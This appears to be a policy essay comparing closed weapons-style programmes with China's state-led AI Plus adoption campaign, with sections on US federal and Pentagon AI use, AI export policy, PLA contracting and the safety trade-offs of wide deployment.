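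Workers could also resist. Taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's driverless taxis, and Sheehan heard that the NDRC was increasingly worried about unemployment. The directive includes a sentence on assessing the risks to jobs, which he thinks was new for such a high-level Chinese document on AI.

### The reply

Sheehan also gives the case for the programme. The shortage of money is least severe in rich places such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, which also have most of the AI companies and many of the factories. If projects there work, private companies elsewhere can copy them without a subsidy. Electricity spread in a similar way, reaching profitable cities first and farms much later.

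Investors had begun to return by early 2026. Two Chinese AI companies, Zhipu and MiniMax, sold shares in Hong Kong in January and raised more than $1 billion between them. The sum is small by American standards, and it went to companies that build models rather than those that adapt them for customers, so it is evidence against only part of the sceptics' argument about money.

Low prices also help AI buyers. A price war hurts DeepSeek's competitors, but it lets a factory owner try several models for very little money. Cheap electricity helped American manufacturers in the same way, regardless of its effect on utilities' profits. A price war has some advantages for a government that cares more about adoption than about AI companies' earnings, provided enough of the companies survive.

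Trying many things at once inevitably produces some waste, so waste is a weaker objection than it seems. Sheehan thinks that many projects under Internet Plus and the 2017 AI plan were useless, but that both campaigns had a real effect overall. He observed both campaigns firsthand and interviewed entrepreneurs and investors, though he admits that nobody can fully separate the policies' effect from growth that was already happening.

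AI Plus will probably do best where companies already have engineers and a strong reason to automate, as many large manufacturers do. Small businesses and hospitals in poorer provinces are much less promising, because they lack money and skilled staff. China could easily declare in 2027 that it has met its 70 percent target, mostly because of phones and chatbots, while the slower change Ding considers decisive has hardly begun.

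### Does China also want AGI?

Many Chinese AI companies openly want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has called it the company's goal since 2023. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a step towards superintelligence. These companies' ambitions resemble those of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and are not evidence of a state programme.

The Chinese state has also shown some interest in artificial general intelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and the following month the city of Beijing issued measures to promote it. Translators often render the phrase as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as an ordinary chatbot. A clearer sign is the government's support for the Beijing Institute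 for General Artificial Intelligence, whose scientists are looking for a route to human-like intelligence that depends less on huge amounts of data.

AI Plus, by contrast, emphasises applications over AGI. Sheehan notes that the State Council did not present AGI as the source of the changes it wants and paid fairly little attention to frontier models. The council did ask for new model designs and very large computing clusters, which would be useful for building AGI, but these take up a few lines in a long list of applications. Sheehan also quotes a Chinese security scholar who wrote, "The next stage of generative AI isn't AGI. It's application scenarios!"

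Julian Gewirtz, an American China specialist, has suggested that the public emphasis on applications could hide an AGI programme. Sheehan agrees that this is possible, but replies that AI Plus will be the Party's largest effort to direct China's limited money, chips and skilled people, so it is a good sign of what Chinese leaders want most. The Central Committee's proposals for the Five-Year Plan support Sheehan's view. They reserve "extraordinary measures" for a list of technologies that includes chips, machine tools and basic software, and treat AI mainly as something to develop and apply throughout the economy.

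The lithography project in Shenzhen shows that China can run a closed programme for years before outsiders learn much about it, so the lack of public evidence for a secret AGI project is only moderately reassuring. But a secret AGI project would need many advanced chips, and in 2026 Beijing held back imports of Nvidia H200s that Washington had already approved. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the others, would have had a strong reason to let the chips in.

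The delay could also mean that Chinese leaders want AGI but expect it to take longer, and would rather build it on chips that Washington cannot cut off. The evidence fits this explanation about as well as it fits a lack of interest, and much better than it fits Jacob Helberg's claim in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI. Signs that Beijing had decided to race might include officials diverting companies' computing power to a single project, or leading Chinese researchers suddenly ceasing to publish, as American physicists did in 1940.

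## Closed weapons programmes and state-led adoption compared

A government has to organise people very differently to build an atomic bomb than to get hospitals to use AI. The table compares closed programmes and state-led adoption in their purest forms. The examples of closed programmes are the Manhattan Project and the lithography laboratory in Shenzhen, while the account of state-led adoption is based mostly on AI Plus.

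| | Closed programme | State-led adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One defined thing, such as a bomb or a chip-making machine | Wider use of a technology across the economy |
| End point | A test that works | None, only dates and percentages |
| Secrecy | High, with staff knowing little beyond their own task | Low, because users have to know about the technology |
| Who pays | Almost entirely the central government | Local governments, companies and users, with some central money |
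| Who decides | A few officials and one director | Thousands of officials, managers and buyers |
| Measure of success | Whether the thing works | Higher productivity in principle, numbers of users in practice |
| How knowledge leaks | Through spies and recruited staff | Through products, publications and open-weight models |
| How failure shows | Late, and sometimes only after the secrecy ends | Early and piecemeal, as unused software and idle data centres |
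| How a rival is likely to read it | As a threat, once the rival finds out | As commercial competition, unless the armed forces are adopting the technology too |

Officials who run an adoption campaign can disguise failure because they choose what to count. Weapons builders can't claim partial success if their bomb doesn't explode. But a closed programme that never reaches a test can absorb money for years, and the careers of the few people who know about it often depend on it.

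### When wider use beats a better model

Ding's theory implies that wider use can make up for weaker models, and a simple formula shows by how much. Let *b* be the average yearly benefit to each user and *s* the share of people who use AI. The national gain per person is:

- gain = *b* × *s*

Suppose country A's models are worth $1,000 a year to each user, and 30 percent of people use them. Country B's are worth $800, but 45 percent of people use them, so country B gains $360 per person to country A's $300. To catch up without finding more users, country A would need models worth $1,200 to each user, 50 percent more than country B's. In general, country A gains more per person only if its benefit per user divided by country B's is greater than country B's share of users divided by country A's.

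People usually measure a lead in AI in months, which can be converted into a ratio of benefit per user. Suppose the benefit per user grows by a factor *r* each year, and country B follows the same path *m* months behind country A. Country A's benefit per user is then *r* to the power of *m*/12 times country B's. The table shows how far behind country B could be and still gain as much per person as country A.

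| Country B's user share divided by country A's | Affordable lag if the benefit doubles each year | Affordable lag if it grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 4 months | 1 month |
| 1.5 | 7 months | 2 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 19 months | 6 months |

Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that China's best models were "several months or more" behind America's (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). If the benefit to each user doubles each year, a country seven months behind could draw level with one and a half times as many users per head. If the benefit grows tenfold each year, a country six months behind would need about three times the American share of users. Microsoft's latest estimate is that a third of working-age Americans use generative AI, so nearly everyone of working age in China would have to use it. Tenfold growth seems unlikely, because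 a model that scores far better on tests does not make an office ten times as productive.

The formula assumes the same gain for every user, but the people who gain most from a technology often adopt it early, so doubling the number of users would probably less than double the gain. It also measures the gain per person rather than the national total. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses Microsoft's estimates from November 2025 to calculate that about 58 million working-age Americans and 150 million Chinese used AI. China therefore had 2.6 times as many users despite its lower adoption rate, although an hour saved is worth more where wages are higher.

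Some AI capabilities are valuable even if only one organisation uses them. An intelligence agency with a model that can break into any network gains nothing from a million other people using it. In such a case, user share doesn't matter, and a lead of a few months could be decisive.

### Where each approach fits

A closed programme makes sense when a country benefits from having a technology rather than from using it widely. Engineers also need to know what the technology must do and have good reason to think they can build it. The state adds less if companies would fund the work anyway. The lithography project meets these conditions quite well. A programme to build AGI meets them only if AGI has a clear definition and gives its first owner a decisive advantage.

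State-led adoption suits a technology that already works but needs adapting to each workplace. A factory manager usually knows better than a planner in the capital which machines break down. This approach also works only where mistakes do little harm. A clinic can try an AI scheduling system and drop it a month later, but nobody should learn by trial and error how to use AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

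A technology can move from a closed weapons programme to state-led adoption, and its secret origins may shape how people use it later. The United States opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. Most of them built light-water reactors, the type the navy had developed for submarines, which needed a compact reactor far more than cheap electricity.

### American efforts at adoption

The United States has no national target like China's, but its government is adopting AI quickly. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier. About half were in operation or on trial. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 41 agencies that reported uses in 2025, up from 21 in 2023, with a few large agencies reporting far more than the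 rest. These lists are a weak measure of adoption, since one entry can be a tool for ten people or for a whole department.

The closest American counterpart to a Chinese campaign is in the armed forces. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the rushed start. A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on office computers, and people in at least one army office wondered whether hackers had put it there. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered everyone to start using the platform immediately and make AI part of their "battle rhythm every single day".

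By the end of August 2026 GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million. Most had joined by June, when CDAO (2026), the Pentagon's AI office, reported more than 1.6 million. The figure has the same weakness as China's 70 percent target, since it may include people who logged in once because Hegseth told them to. Nobody has published figures for the time saved. Most of the work is routine and unclassified, such as personnel, supplies and contracts, and ordinary office software already helps with it.

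The Pentagon also depends on companies that can set terms for how their products are used. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to agree not to use its models for autonomous weapons or surveillance. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk". A judge ruled in August that the designation was unlawful. DuPont, by contrast, made plutonium for the wartime army without setting conditions on its use.

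### Exports of American AI

Washington is also trying to get other countries to use American AI. Trump ordered an export programme in 2025, and the Commerce Department invited proposals in April 2026. Groups of companies had to offer a complete package, from chips and data storage to models, security and applications. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) explains that the programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies.

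The Commerce Department received 78 applications for its AI export programme, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). This was three times as many as officials had expected. In *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026), David Fogel, a Commerce official, says, "This is a race America has to win." Fogel was using the language of a race even for a policy of diffusion, which aims to persuade foreigners to buy American products.

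On 16 November the department chose 33 groups. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counts only 19 lead companies, because some lead several groups. It also notes that selection brings government support but no contract. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". Sellers get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A second route opened on 30 November for companies that want to sell only the parts a particular customer needs.

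The government also negotiates large sales directly. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a late-November agreement to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars. The same month, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote use of such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls. American policy therefore spreads the technology among friendly countries but withholds its most powerful part from China.

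Exports do less for American productivity than adoption at home. If a bank in Doha works faster because of American chips, most of that gain goes to Qatar, while the United States gets sales revenue and perhaps some influence. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the programme should be a tool of statecraft rather than a way to approve deals that companies would make anyway. This is a reasonable test, because a loan can persuade a government to choose an American system over Huawei's, whereas a faster licence for a sale already agreed mostly helps the seller.

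The programme also has to compete with free products. Chan testified that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. A developer in Kenya can download Alibaba's Qwen in an afternoon without dealing with the US or Chinese government. The American package may appeal more to a government that wants one supplier to build and maintain everything.

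### Chinese military AI

China's armed forces are adopting AI too, under a policy called military-civil fusion, which aims to let them draw on civilian companies and universities. Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to defence policy, though Beijing now uses the term less often in public.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) awarded in 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector. But among the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies had started after 2010.

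Some of these companies probably have state ties they do not report, so the finding is weaker evidence of a private defence industry than it seems. McFaul and colleagues also cannot tell whether the official policy caused the change or companies simply saw a new customer. Either way, most of the newer suppliers are not under American sanctions, and Washington would find it hard to restrict hundreds of small firms that also sell to civilians.

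The contracts were small, averaging about $256,000 across the 2,090 notices that gave a price, which totalled $535.5 million. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) found a similar pattern in more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. Most had modest budgets and often allowed only three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. PLA units asked for systems to find American ships and submarines, produce and detect deepfakes, and control more than 80 aircraft at once. They also wanted software to help commanders make decisions, partly because the PLA sees weaknesses in its officers.

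Many offices are buying small things to see what works, which looks much more like AI Plus than the Manhattan Project. But both studies used only public documents, so a large secret project would not appear in them.

The PLA gave up some secrecy to buy this way. Probasco and colleagues were struck by how openly the requests described sensitive abilities, and think the aim was to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry. Publishing the requests let start-ups learn of contracts they could bid for, but it also let researchers in Washington read what Chinese officers wanted. The notices are no longer available online.

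American officials treat China's civilian progress as a military matter. The Department of War's annual *Report to Congress on Military and Security Developments* (2025) describes a Chinese strategy of mobilising the whole nation against the United States. DefenseScoop (2025) quotes its passage on Chinese companies and universities narrowing the gap in language models. A Chinese analyst could find Hegseth's order to use AI every day equally threatening. Adoption alarms a rival less than a secret weapon does, but much of that difference disappears when the same companies supply hospitals and armies.

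### Effects on safety

A closed programme can keep a dangerous system away from thieves, terrorists and careless users, but also from people who might notice what is wrong with it. The Hanford plutonium plant released radioactive iodine during the 1940s, and residents downwind did not learn how much until the government published its records in 1986. The plant's managers knew about the releases, but nobody outside could press them to stop.

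Wide use exposes faults much faster. Suppose an AI model gives a dangerously wrong answer once in a million uses. A team that runs 10,000 tests has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. If the public uses the model 10 million times a day, the fault will appear about ten times on the first day. Somebody still has to recognise the fault and report it, so adoption improves safety most where companies and governments collect incident reports. A fault that could cause a catastrophe has to be found before the model is released.

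Wide use also gives more people the chance to misuse a system. Chan warns that someone could divide a harmful task between American and Chinese models so that no company sees enough of it to become suspicious. He also cites evaluations, by the American government's AI testing centre and others, that found Chinese models easier to trick into ignoring their safety rules. A company can correct a model on its own servers, but it can't correct copies of an open-weight model that users have already downloaded.

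Dependence is a problem that develops more slowly. Once hospitals and power companies have reorganised their work around an AI system, switching it off may do more harm than leaving a known fault in place for a month. The managers of a closed programme with no outside users can stop it if they are willing.

Governments can combine some of the advantages of both approaches. Outside experts could test a model under strict security before release, and companies could then offer it to a few customers first. The 30-day government assessments that Trump requested in June 2026 are a modest step in this direction. They would help less with a model that a laboratory used only for its own research, because no release would trigger them.

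### Who learned the Manhattan Project's lessons?

Burnham and Fixler (2025), in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons*, argue that the Trump administration has misread the Manhattan Project, which it wants to repeat. They work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China. Energy Secretary Chris Wright and others see the project as a rapid, government-funded effort, whereas Burnham and Fixler see it as the result of decades in which the United States attracted talented scientists, supported basic research and shared ideas with allies. In their view, China is now following that example by spending on talent and research, while America is forgetting it.

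They are right about talent. Scientists who had fled fascism in Europe were essential to building the atomic bomb, and China gains a weaker version of the same advantage by recruiting engineers from abroad. Trump's later proposal to halve the National Science Foundation's budget also supports their worry about research.

Their history is less convincing on funding and openness. Universities and private foundations paid for most American academic physics before the war. Large, steady federal funding came afterwards, partly because of a July 1945 report by Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime head of research. Cooperation with Britain was unreliable. The United States stopped sharing most of its bomb research in early 1943 and resumed only after the Quebec Agreement that August.

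The two sides are describing different periods. Wright has in mind the three years in which engineers turned known physics into a weapon, while Burnham and Fixler care more about the decades that produced the physicists. China has borrowed from both. Chan calls its drive for a self-sufficient chip industry "Manhattan Project-like", but he says in the same testimony that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. Roughly speaking, Beijing has copied the wartime project for its chips and done something else for AI as a whole.

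### Should the United States copy China's emphasis on adoption?

Several prominent Americans think their country is too preoccupied with AGI. Eric Schmidt helped write *Superintelligence Strategy*, but he and Selina Xu have since argued that AGI is distracting American companies while China works on near-term uses. Retired general Jack Shanahan and Kevin Frazier of the publication Lawfare want the United States to move closer to China's approach. Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, asks in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* what would change if one country reached AGI six months before the other. He sees merit in both countries' strategies but thinks Americans should be less complacent about their lead in models.

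Others object to the idea of a single AI race. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five, including races to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations. Klaassen and McDonald, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, also criticise the idea of a winner-takes-all contest.

The financial argument for a change is that America's heavy spending on AI may not pay off. Four American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, by Chan's figures, while Alibaba planned about $53 billion over three years. According to CSIS, the American economy grew by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025 if data-centre equipment and software are excluded. If the models do not bring the profits investors expect, a fall in technology shares could hurt the whole country. Having more customers who use AI productively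 would reduce that risk.

But the figures for the two countries conflict, so they don't show that China's approach has produced more adoption. Besides Microsoft's estimate, CSIS cites two business surveys. One from July 2024 found that 83 percent of Chinese organisations and 65 percent of American ones used generative AI. The other, from McKinsey in March 2025, found 56 percent in Greater China and 57 percent in North America.

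China emphasizes adoption partly because its companies have fewer advanced chips and less capital, which leads them to look for efficient models and practical uses. A country with plenty of chips and capital has less reason to make the same choice.

Beijing also relies on methods that would be hard to transfer. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* summarises a paper by Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, who describe China as an "investor-state" with more than 2,000 government investment funds. The city of Liuzhou put 200 million yuan into the robot maker UBTECH to bring it into the local car industry. UBTECH's plant there reportedly built the first robot of a new model in June 2025 and the thousandth in December. That increase in production is impressive, but it doesn't show that the robots made any car factory more productive.

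Chen and Rithmire also warn that China may make more goods than its own consumers will buy. The electric car industry has already had this problem, and CSIS reports that the industry's total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024 as subsidised companies competed. If American officials copied the subsidies, they could expect similar waste, and they would not have the local party officials who help push China's campaigns forward.

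Chan's own proposals are more selective. He wants faster approval of power projects, support for American open-weight models and more computing power for university researchers. The open models would help adoption most directly, since small companies could adapt them cheaply. Some American companies already get this benefit from Chinese models. Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Qwen, and CSIS thinks losing access to Chinese models would hurt American business.

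Washington can pursue both better models and wider use of AI, because private investors pay for most of the models. It could teach people to use AI and advise small businesses, as Chessen and Martell propose, without reducing the supply of chips to OpenAI or Google. A $5 billion programme to train people would cost less than 1 percent of what those four companies planned to spend in 2026.
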